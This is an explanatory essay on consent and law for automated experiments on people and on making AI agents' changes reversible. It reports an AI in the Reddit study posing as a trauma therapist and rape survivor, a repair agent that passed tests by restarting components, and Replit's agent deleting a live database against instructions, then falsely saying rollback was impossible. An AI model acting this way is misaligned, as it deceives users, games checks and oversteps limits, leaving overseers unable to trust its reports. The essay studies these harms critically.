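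Facebook's experiment was much larger than the one on Reddit, but in most respects it intruded less on each person. It filtered genuine posts from friends, which Facebook's software already did every day, while the Zurich system used invented identities and its targets' histories to persuade them. Facebook also ran the service it was testing, whereas the Zurich team used a forum that other people had built and whose rules prohibited the experiment. But if Facebook's change seriously distressed one user in 100,000, about seven people suffered, and no one could have detected this from the tiny average effect.

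### The case against asking every time

Companies, schools and hospitals often change their practices without asking for consent. A hospital may put up a poster reminding doctors of safety precautions, or print the reminder on their badges, and few patients would expect to be consulted. But if it uses posters in some wards and badges in others to find out which prevents more infections, some people object.

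Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that people often rated a randomised comparison of two policies as inappropriate, even though other participants rated imposing either policy on everyone as acceptable (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*). Meyer had earlier called this the "A/B illusion". If organisations need consent to compare two policies but not to impose one, they have a reason to choose one without testing it, and if they choose wrongly, everyone may get the worse policy for years.

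Asking for consent can also bias the results. Households that volunteer for a test that cuts their heating may have warmer homes or more interest in saving energy than the rest, and they may behave differently because they know about the cut. The results would then be a poor guide to what would happen in other homes.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) offered another explanation for the objections in a published reply, *The minimum mean paradox*. Suppose half the public rates policy A at 5 out of 5 and policy B at 2, while the other half gives the opposite ratings. Each policy has an average of 3.5. If everyone judges an experiment by the policy they like less, everyone rates it at 2. The experiment looks much less popular than either policy, although nobody dislikes experimenting as such. In general,

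mean of min(A, B) ≤ min(mean of A, mean of B)

so comparing the averages of separate groups can make an aversion to experiments appear where there is none.

Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer (2020) then asked the same people to judge both policies and the experiment comparing them. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* reports five studies with 1,955 participants, in which people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. The aversion is therefore real for some people, though the averages in the earlier work may have made it look larger than it is.

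These results don't show that the objectors are wrong. A patient may accept a treatment because the doctor thinks it is best for them, and reasonably feel differently about one chosen at random to produce information. Perhaps companies should also ask for consent to some of the changes they now impose. But the argument about inconsistency is strong when an organisation could properly give either version to everyone, competent people don't know which is better, and the test involves no deception or added risk. Comparing two ways of ranking hotels would usually meet these conditions.

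The Zurich experiment does not meet this condition, because the researchers had no right to impose invented personas on the forum. Facebook's experiment is a harder case. The company was entitled to filter news feeds, but it hid friends' good news to study emotion, and there is no sign that anyone proposed this as an improvement. A company that defends an experiment as a choice between two ordinary policies should be able to say which one it was considering for release.

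Autonomous experimentation weakens the argument further. The argument depends on somebody having judged both versions acceptable, and nobody has done so when an agent writes a new version and starts testing it before anyone has looked. The utility could reasonably compare a 0.5 °C cut at five o'clock with the same cut at six, in homes where doctors see no danger in either. It could not use this argument to defend a 1.5 °C cut in a frail person's home, because it should not make that cut there even without an experiment.

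### What can replace a separate agreement for every test

Broad consent lets people agree once to a class of changes. It works only if the limits describe what can happen to them. Consent to "tests to improve efficiency" could cover almost anything the heating AI invents, including a study of when people go out. A better agreement might allow cuts of up to 1 °C, for at most an hour, on at most two evenings a week, with no room falling below 18 °C. It would bar any other use of the data and end after one winter. The AI could try many schedules within those limits, and separate software would block anything outside them. If the AI proposed a deeper cut, the utility would have to ask for consent again.

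The Zurich group's application shows how a broad permission can fail when it leaves the methods open. The committee could have ruled out methods such as inventing personal histories and making inferences about individuals, and the AI would still have had plenty of room to vary its arguments. The committee could also have required the team to come back before changing those limits.

Notice with an opt-out requires less effort from people, because the company tells them about the test and includes everyone who doesn't object. This is reasonable for a minor change that people can easily notice and reverse, such as moving a button on a website. It works poorly for the heating test. Customers who don't object may agree, but they may also not have read the letter, or they may live with someone at greater risk. A company that chooses this method should measure how many people saw and understood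 the notice, because even a very low opt-out rate is weak evidence of consent if few people knew they had a choice.

Some experiments affect a community as well as its individual members. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the forum r/ChangeMyView with a school, where researchers ask the administration before they begin. Moderators know the rules and can recognise a risk that outsiders miss. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, although they would have refused this study. Researchers have to accept that moderators may refuse. They should also get any individual consent that the test requires, because a moderator can't agree on a member's behalf to a profile of that member's politics.

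Similarly, if some of the homes enrolled in the heating test are in sheltered housing for older people, the utility should ask the manager first. The manager may know which flats are hard to heat and who has just come home from hospital. The manager's refusal could protect everyone in the building, and residents could still say no individually if the manager agreed.

### When researchers may explain afterwards

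Ethics committees sometimes waive consent for studies that would not work if people knew about them. Hurst would check that the risk is no greater than that of daily life, that no other method can answer the question, and that the knowledge gained is worth the waiver. She would also require the researchers to tell participants as soon as possible what happened and why, and to let them withdraw their data. Sen and colleagues list similar conditions from US regulations, which also require that the waiver not harm participants' rights or welfare.

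Hurst thinks the Reddit study would probably not have counted as low-risk, because its AI posed as a trauma therapist. But she admits she might not have foreseen the AI doing that had she been on the committee. A committee that can't read an AI's messages in advance can still approve limits on them or require a person to check each one. The researchers say one of them read every comment the AI wrote on Reddit. If so, that check failed, because the person let the rape survivor's story through.

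The debriefing was also poor. The researchers told the moderators, who waited for the university's reply and informed the community almost six weeks later. By then, many people had deleted their posts. The number of discussions is uncertain, since the draft reports 1,061 posts and the released archive covers 1,515 threads. Researchers who plan to debrief people afterward need an accurate record of whom they reached and a way to contact them. An AI that experiments without a fixed end date also needs scheduled debriefings, perhaps monthly, because otherwise the people affected may never be told.

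A waiver would not suit the heating test, because the risk to frail people is far from minimal and the utility has every resident's address, so it can ask them for consent. An apology after the winter would not help a resident who had already become ill.

### When nobody can opt out

If the thermostats all return to normal at once and overload a local network, the failure will affect people who never enrolled. The utility can't test the network only on the residents who consent, and it wouldn't make sense to let one shopkeeper veto every change to the power supply. In such cases, representatives may have to decide for everyone who depends on the system.

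For the heating test, the representatives might include customers, a doctor, someone from a disability organisation and the manager of a local clinic. They would need to see the estimates of a power failure before the test, have access to an engineer who doesn't work for the utility, and be able to refuse. If they can't refuse, they are only being consulted. McKee cites Sherry Arnstein's 1969 warning that participation without a redistribution of power is empty and frustrating for the powerless. Sen and colleagues suggest that public engagement in challenge studies should grow with the risk, which also seems right here. A test that might dim the lights for a second needs less discussion than one that might cut off a clinic's electricity.

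Representatives can reasonably accept a small inconvenience on others' behalf when everyone shares it. They have much less right to accept a serious danger that falls on a few people who can't speak for themselves. For example, a panel of representatives could approve a staggered return to normal heating, but it could not agree on a particular woman's behalf that she should sleep in a cold room.

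### The relative whom nobody asked

Suppose the healthy customer whose mother has recently moved in is invited to join the heating test. He understands it, wants the discount and agrees freely. His consent would be valid if he lived alone, but his mother is frail, spends every evening at home and hasn't been asked. Although his signature gives the utility access to the thermostat, he has no right to accept a risk to her health.

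Sen and colleagues say that researchers running medical challenge studies have to monitor the danger of an infection spreading to others and explain it to volunteers. The utility should likewise tell customers that a heating cut affects everyone at home, and require the agreement of every adult who lives there. It should leave out any home where a resident has dementia and can't make the decision. A notice on the thermostat, with a button that restores the heating at once, would reach some people who never see the customer's post or email. It wouldn't help anyone who is asleep or too confused to use it.

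Whether the utility counts silence as consent or as refusal makes a large difference. In about 100 households, the 1.5 °C cut would make someone ill. If, for illustration, 60% of them read the utility's letter and 90% of those recognise the danger and say no, then with an opt-out 54 of the 100 would leave and 46 would remain in the test. If the utility counted silence as refusal, the 40 households that never read the letter would also be left out, and only 6 would remain.

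Those six households would have agreed because someone misjudged the danger or, like the customer with a new lodger in the spare room, didn't think to mention it. Even with a better form, the utility would miss some households like these, so it has to choose a cut that would be safe even in a home that should have said no. The thermostats have to enforce that limit whatever the AI proposes.

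## Meeting the legal conditions for a test on people

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act require tests of AI systems on people to have a written plan, approval from a national authority, informed consent and a way to reverse the AI's decisions. But these articles apply only to systems that the Act treats as high-risk, and only to tests before a system's release, so they don't cover most experiments on recommendation feeds. In the United States, whether the main federal rule on research ethics applies depends largely on who pays for a study and what it is for, so it doesn't cover most company tests either.

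### What applies now

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new provisions on real-world testing began to apply.

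The Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping technical records. The later dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's bans, including the ban on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 60 and 61, on real-world testing |
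| 2 August 2027 | Every Member State must have a regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

This order leaves a 16-month gap. A test that meets the Act's conditions doesn't count as putting a system into service, so a company can try an unfinished system on people without first fulfilling every duty for high-risk systems. But those duties don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027 anyway. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is also postponed, so a company might argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that Article 60 therefore can't bind it. That argument seems weak, because lawmakers didn't postpone Article 60, which refers directly to the systems listed in Annex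 III, so a cautious company would follow it now.

Article 60 also requires the Commission to specify the details of a testing plan in an implementing act, a legal instrument that sets out how to apply a law. The Omnibus kept this requirement. Before writing a plan, a company should check whether the Commission has adopted that act, because the AI Act itself defines a plan's contents in only one sentence.

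### Which systems and tests Article 60 covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act. Article 60 originally covered the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The Omnibus extended it to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

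For another group of products, including aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each Member State decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework, with a plan that the company and the authority agree on. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but it doesn't have to include the one about reversing the AI's decisions. That may be sensible for a machine whose movements can't be undone, but it leaves the people nearby more dependent on the framework's general duty to protect health and safety.

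Article 60 covers tests "before the placing on the market or the putting into service" of a system. This fits a new medical device that a company tries in a few hospitals before selling it, but it fits autonomous experimentation badly, because an AI that improves a live service does most of its testing after release. From December 2027, high-risk systems in service will have to meet the Act's general requirements, but these don't include asking people for consent to each experiment.

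Even those requirements may not apply to older systems. If a company put an Annex III system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design. An agent that rewrites its own code could make such a change without anyone noticing, so the company would have to track what the agent altered and decide when the changes became significant.

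### Whether the heating AI is high-risk

Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of heating or electricity. If the utility operates in the EU, it might say that its AI only moves demand away from the evening peak, which improves efficiency and has nothing to do with safety.

The Omnibus gives this argument some support. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience isn't a safety component. But Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A fault in the heating AI could switch off the heating in thousands of homes on a freezing night, or return it all to full power at once and overload the network. The AI therefore very probably counts as a safety component and is high-risk.

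The utility would have a better case if separate equipment kept every room above a safe temperature and restored heating in stages, whatever the AI commanded. A faulty AI could then do much less damage. The authority would need evidence that this equipment worked, since the utility could otherwise easily avoid the rules.

The legal test also does not cover the main danger in the example. The 1.5 °C cut makes some frail residents ill even when the software works as intended. The AI is classified as high-risk because it might malfunction, not because of the harm the utility is about to cause.

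Article 60 applies to trials run before an AI goes into service, so it doesn't cover the heating AI's next trial on customers if that AI is already in service. If the utility wanted to try a new AI before putting it into service, it would have to meet the Article 60 conditions that follow.

### The plan, its approval and its limits

The testing plan describes the test's purpose, method, location, participants and duration, and how the company will monitor it. The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI systems. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.

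A company that receives no answer therefore can't assume that an official considered the test safe, or even read the plan. Approval without an answer is a weak safeguard for a test that could make people ill, so the utility should ask for a written decision even where national law allows it to start without one. Article 60 also leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require.

Article 60 does not specifically address an AI that designs new trials after approval. The Zurich ethics committee approved a project whose methods later changed, and a market surveillance authority could easily approve a plan that changes in the same way. The plan should therefore set firm limits, like those of a broad consent agreement. If the AI proposes anything outside them, the utility should submit a new plan and wait for approval.

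A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why. This rule would allow a heating test from November to April but not a loop with no planned end. The company must also register the test, usually in an EU database but at national level for critical infrastructure.

Article 60 requires effective oversight of the test by people with suitable qualifications and enough time, training and authority. For the heating AI, an engineer can judge the load on the network but probably not the danger of a cold bedroom, so the utility would also need someone with medical knowledge. The requirement that oversight be effective should also limit the pace of testing, because one doctor might be able to assess two new schedules a week but not a hundred.

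The company must be able to reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions, but this condition doesn't require their effects to be reversible. The utility can reverse a thermostat setting within minutes, so it could meet the condition even though a resident had already fallen ill.

The Act requires appropriate protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it doesn't define "appropriate". It also doesn't mention illness, so this condition might not cover a forty-year-old recovering from pneumonia. The utility should exclude everyone for whom the cold is dangerous, whether or not they fit the legal description.

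The authority can inspect a test without warning. Under Article 76, it can also order changes, suspend the test or end it if a serious incident occurs or the company appears to have broken the conditions.

### What consent must contain

Before the test begins, each subject must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to explain in clear and concise language:

- the nature and purpose of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
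- the conditions of the test and how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage
- how to ask the company to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions
- the test's identification number and whom to contact for more information.

The company must date and record the consent and give the person a copy. The Act's definition of informed consent requires information on everything about the test that is relevant to the person's decision. That includes the chance of becoming ill, even though the list mentions "inconvenience" and not risks to health. A utility that told people only that their evening would be slightly cooler would not have obtained valid consent.

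The definition also refers to a "particular" test. The broad consent described in the previous section could probably meet this requirement if it covered one approved plan with strict limits. Consent to any experiment the AI might invent would be much harder to defend.

People who leave can ask the company to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Leaving doesn't undo what the company has already done. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes what an AI learned from the person's data, so a company could delete the readings and keep a model trained on them. The utility also shouldn't take back a discount someone has already received, because that would be an obvious disadvantage of leaving.

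As an exception, the authorities may test a law-enforcement system without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its results may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the authorities must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards.

The rules are less clear about bystanders. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in real-world testing. The customer who signs the form is plainly a subject, but his frail mother only lives in the house that the AI makes colder. A court might decide that she participates because the test deliberately changes her surroundings. It might also decide that she doesn't, in which case Article 61 wouldn't require anyone to ask for her consent, so a utility that wants to protect her can't rely on the definition.

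### Duties after a serious incident

Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to anyone's health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They count whether the AI caused them directly or indirectly, and the person harmed doesn't have to be a test subject. If the customer's mother became seriously ill because of the cold, her illness would count even if the utility had never needed her consent.

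The company must act immediately to reduce the danger. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the AI system if the test ends for this reason.

The company must report the incident to the authority as soon as it finds a causal link with the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

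A company can report only what it knows about. Thermostat readings don't show whether a resident has gone to hospital, and the family may have no reason to suspect the heating. If the utility never asked about residents' health, it might honestly report no incidents after making several people ill. The testing plan has to describe the monitoring, so the authority could refuse to approve the plan until the utility arranged to call households during the test.

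After reporting an incident, the company must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This could be difficult with an agent that rewrites its own code, because its next rewrite might replace the version that caused the harm. The utility should restore the heating at once, stop the agent from making further changes, and save its code, stored results and logs. It can then repair a copy without destroying the evidence.

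The company remains liable for damage under EU and national law, so a resident could seek compensation even if the utility had followed an approved plan.

### Testing inside a regulatory sandbox

A company can instead apply to join an AI regulatory sandbox under Article 57, where an authority supervises its work for a limited time. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as agreement. The authority gives guidance as the work proceeds and writes a report at the end, which the company can use to help show that its system complies with the Act.

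A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't receive an administrative fine for infringing the AI Act. It still has to pay for any damage the experiment causes to other people. If nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently.

Article 76 makes some protections more flexible than in an ordinary test. The authority can waive the six-month limit and the specific condition on protecting people who are vulnerable through age or disability, but the Act gives no similar power to waive consent. The authority must still agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. Even so, a utility with elderly customers should ask the authority to put its protections for them in writing.

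Article 59 also allows some personal data collected for another purpose to be reused to develop AI for energy sustainability or other public interests. Old heating records might qualify, in which case the utility could use them to improve its model of how homes cool. It couldn't rely on Article 59 to make decisions affecting the people in those records, such as choosing which of their homes to make colder.

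A regulatory sandbox could suit an AI that keeps proposing new trials, because the authority would remain involved and could revise the limits. How useful it is depends on whether officials can follow the AI's work. Member States have until August 2027 to open one, a year longer than under the original Act, so some utilities may have nowhere to apply yet. The Commission's AI Office may open an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises, including those built into very large online platforms.

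### Tests that fall outside the high-risk rules

Recommending videos or products generally isn't a high-risk use, so Article 60 would not protect a viewer from the kind of experiment that YouTube's agents run. The Act does ban AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An experimental button that hurries shoppers into buying a kettle would rarely fall under this ban.

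The Digital Services Act, another EU law, sets stricter duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these platforms must assess whether their services, including their recommendation systems, create systemic risks such as harm to public health, children or elections. They must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer a version of each recommendation feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

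A platform must also assess the risks before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on them. A ten-line change by one of YouTube's agents would seldom reach that threshold. A hundred such changes a week could together have a large effect, but a platform that judged each change separately might overlook it. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to obtain consent for ordinary A/B tests, tell each user about them or wait for an authority to approve them.

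The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems built into these platforms. The European Union treats the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act as the starting point. This may make it easier for one body to see how a platform's AI behaves, but it gives users no new right to refuse an experiment.

The AI Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university could argue that the Act doesn't cover an experiment like the one on Reddit. The university's ethics committee might then be the main safeguard.

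If the heating AI turned out not to be high-risk, the utility wouldn't need a testing plan, an authority's approval or consent under Article 61, and the AI Act wouldn't require it to report an illness. Laws on data protection, consumer protection, product safety and liability would still apply. For example, a questionnaire about frail residents collects health data, which EU data protection law allows only under strict conditions. These laws might give an injured resident a remedy, but none would reliably make someone examine the experiment before it began.

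### When US law requires ethics review

The main US rule on research with people is the Common Rule, a regulation shared by about twenty federal departments and agencies. It generally requires a study to get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges the ethics of research and checks that the study's risks are reasonable and as low as possible.

The rule applies when one of those agencies conducts, funds or otherwise regulates the work. The work must also be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and it must involve human subjects. These include people a researcher obtains information about by interacting with them or changing their surroundings.

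Most product tests fall outside the rule because the company pays for them itself. Many would fall outside it even with federal money, since a company that compares two versions of a checkout page usually wants to know which sells more, not to discover something general about people. Planning to publish the findings can suggest that a test is research, but it doesn't bring a privately funded test under the rule. The rule didn't require a review of Facebook's experiment on news feeds because the experiment was privately funded.

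Some rules also cover privately funded research. The Food and Drug Administration's own rules require ethics review for many trials of drugs and medical devices, even when a company pays for them. Maryland law extends the federal protections to research with human subjects in the state, regardless of who funds it. A company can still argue that its product test isn't research.

The Common Rule also exempts some brief and harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance. A heating cut that could make a frail person ill wouldn't qualify. If a US utility received a grant from the Department of Energy to study how households respond to such cuts, a review board would have to examine the plan. The board could require the utility to exclude frail residents and stop the test if anyone became ill. If the utility paid for the same test itself to reduce its costs, the Common Rule wouldn't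 require a review. The utility should still hire an independent review board for a test in people's homes.

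## Making sure a change can be undone

Engineers may call a change reversible because they can restore the old configuration, the earlier state of the system, or the earlier condition of the people affected. In the heating test, a command returns the thermostat's setting to 20 °C within seconds, but the room takes hours to warm up, and a resident who has caught pneumonia may never fully recover.

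The draughty home from the building model, which cools from 20 °C to 18.5 °C in about 70 minutes, shows how far the setting and the room can drift apart. Suppose that, with 0 °C outside, its boiler at full power could eventually hold the home at 30 °C. After the cut, the room warms according to

T(t) = 30 − 11.5 × e^(−t/15)

and reaches 20 °C again after about 2.1 hours. A cut that the utility describes as lasting two hours therefore keeps this room cooler than usual for about four. If an engineer cancelled the test after 70 minutes, the resident would still have about two hours to wait.

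The EU's condition that a company must be able to reverse an AI's decisions concerns the setting, which is the easy part to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents in general. A developer can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only sometimes reverse what the agent has done to the world. Software engineers have good methods for restoring configurations and databases, but very few for undoing effects on people.

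### Keeping the old version

The simplest way to make a change reversible is to save the old version first. In a versioned configuration, each change creates a new numbered version and leaves the earlier ones intact, so a change can be rolled back by making an earlier version current again. A snapshot copies a system's whole state at one moment, such as everything in a customer database at five o'clock.

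Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested whether a change to an AI agent's instructions can be undone without a saved copy of the old ones. They changed the instructions of an agent that handles simulated airline customers, undid the change, and measured the share of tasks that had the same outcome as before. An unchanged agent scored 95%, because the agent and the simulated customers vary from run to run. Restoring the saved instructions also gave 95%. The researchers then hid the old instructions and had an AI write new ones to undo the change. Its three attempts scored 75%, 83% and 90%, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent on the same tasks. The three attempts were similar, so they test only one kind of reconstruction, but the results are a good reason to prefer a stored copy to one rebuilt by an AI.

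Restoring a stored copy can also erase work that other people have done since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had software edit four small text files, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the unwanted edit, kept that work in all four files. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

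The utility could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the AI lowers a thermostat from 20 °C to 18.5 °C at five, and at six a parent turns it up to 21 °C for a new baby. If the utility restores its earlier snapshot at seven, it sets the thermostat back to 20 °C and makes the baby's room colder. The rollback should change only those thermostats that are still at the AI's setting.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. They also require that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. This last condition excludes most live tests, since their purpose is to see how people respond.

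### Grouping steps and holding some back

A transaction groups steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Banks use transactions for transfers because taking money from one account without adding it to the other would be worse than doing nothing. The software records the starting state, carries out the steps provisionally and checks the result. It then either commits the changes, which makes them final, or discards them.

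*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. The software runs reversible changes on a private copy of the agent's files, and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Reading logs and sending a summary are both ordinary, so checking each step alone might not catch the problem. Cordon can trace the message back to the key and block it before anyone receives it.

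An agent without protection committed a forbidden action in all 45 risky workflows. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45, and Cordon stopped them all. The researchers designed Cordon and chose the comparison, so a company can't infer from the perfect score how often Cordon would miss something in daily use. Cordon's approach is still sound, because withholding a message is much easier than recalling it.

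The heating AI could hold its commands in an outbox. It would prepare new settings for 300 homes on one street, and separate software would check the expected load and the lowest permitted temperature in every home before releasing any of the settings. The delay would do little harm, but the checks couldn't protect a resident whose illness nobody had recorded.

### Compensating for what remains

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset some of the damage. The usual method is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an action that counteracts it. If an agent has reserved a hotel and a flight and then can't get the visa, it cancels the flight and the hotel.

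The sequence in which actions are undone matters when one depends on another. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each action, works out which actions depend on others, and compensates for the dependent ones first. If an agent created a customer account and then placed an order through it, the software would cancel the order before closing the account. Closing the account first might leave an order that nobody could access.

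Compensation usually doesn't undo an action completely. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, and a correction doesn't reach everyone who read the original message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends deciding beforehand which actions can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. It also notes that agents working at the same time may have to coordinate their compensation, because one agent's correction can disrupt another's work.

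An agent may not know whether it has anything to undo. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error and may pay again. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused this fault in 12 simulated business tasks. Without faults, agents completed 83.5% of runs. When a confirmation was lost in tasks they had completed without faults, they recovered properly in 46.7% of runs. Agents that just tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of all their runs with a lost confirmation.

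One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats. The keys eliminated duplicates in the three tasks whose systems supported them. Most of the other tasks used systems that did not, so duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of runs overall. The main experiment used two small language models, but the researchers report that tests with commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

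This problem affects rollback too. Suppose the heating AI ends a test by sending the command "raise by 1.5 °C". The thermostat makes the change, but its reply gets lost, so the AI sends the command again and the setting ends up 1.5 °C too high. The command "set to 20 °C" is safer because sending it twice still leaves the setting at 20 °C.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

Agents that repair cloud services have to change systems that are already failing, and a bad repair can make the failure worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent detects the failure, a second diagnoses it, a third plans and carries out a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

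STRATUS measures how bad a state *s* is with the formula

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. Before a repair, STRATUS records the starting state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything, and STRATUS measures μ again. If the figure is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent goes back through a stack of recorded actions and reverses the latest one first.

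In one of the paper's examples, a repair moves work off a faulty machine. The severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the state with severity 15 and can try something else. STRATUS also refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

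Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on emulated cloud systems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one set of 13 repair problems, it solved nine (69%), while the next-best agent solved 46%. STRATUS solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and the obvious explanation is that each failed repair left a messier system for the next attempt. A newer model would probably succeed more often on its first attempt and gain less from being able to undo.

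In a second set of tests, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. In eight problems, it exploited a weakness in the test by restarting the failing component, which made the fault disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a restart might not fix a persistent fault in a real system.

They also prove that the severity never rises above its starting value in any "externally visible" state, meaning one that other agents can observe between repairs. This definition leaves out the moment when the severity reaches 30, even though customers using the service at that moment would notice it. The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard to achieve when a repair affects other companies' systems or an application's own data.

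If μ included only thermostat faults and overloaded cables, a heating AI built the same way would leave a heating cut in place even when it made someone ill.

Agents for cloud operations are now in real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that one agent, XiHe, helped engineers with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find causes by about a quarter. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-induced errors after more than a year. All such reports come from the operators that built the agents, and faster diagnosis doesn't show that an agent can safely undo a repair. Rollback is still rare in research on agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, and very few of those dealt with effects outside the agent's own system.

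### Penalising lost options

Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to give AI systems a general reason to avoid irreversible actions. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world unreachable that it could have reached if it had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty is

D = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0)

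where N is the number of possible states. R₀(s) is 1 if the agent could have reached state *s* after doing nothing and 0 if it couldn't, and R(s) is the same for the situation after its action. The agent's score is its reward minus β × D, where β sets how much lost options matter.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and a large file can be in one of three states: in place, in a backup or gone. If the agent does nothing, it can still bring about any of the three. If it deletes the only copy, it can no longer reach the first two, so D = 2/3. If it moves the file to the backup, it can still reach all three, so D = 0. Suppose also that the agent gains 1 point for freeing the space and loses 0.1 for moving the file, and that β = 2. Deleting the file then scores 1 − 2 × 2/3, or about −0.33, while moving it scores 0.9, so the agent moves the file even though nobody told it that the file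 was valuable.

Alexander Turner and colleagues suggested a related penalty, attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals it might have had. They later tested it in SafeLife, a group of simulated worlds where a careless agent destroys patterns it has no need to touch.

Relative reachability is difficult to use because designers have to decide which states to count. If they count only thermostat settings, the heating AI gets no penalty for a 1.5 °C cut, because it can still reach every setting. They could also count the residents' health, but the AI would then have to predict who might fall ill, which the utility doesn't know.

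More recent systems for language-model agents often check whether each action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) uses a definition from planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Before the agent acts, the system searches for such a sequence using a structured description of the tools, and blocks the action if undoing it seems too unlikely to succeed. A person can therefore inspect the proposed sequence in advance, whereas STRATUS builds its record as it goes.

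### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted the live database during a freeze meant to prevent all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

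When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which stated that rollback included database changes.

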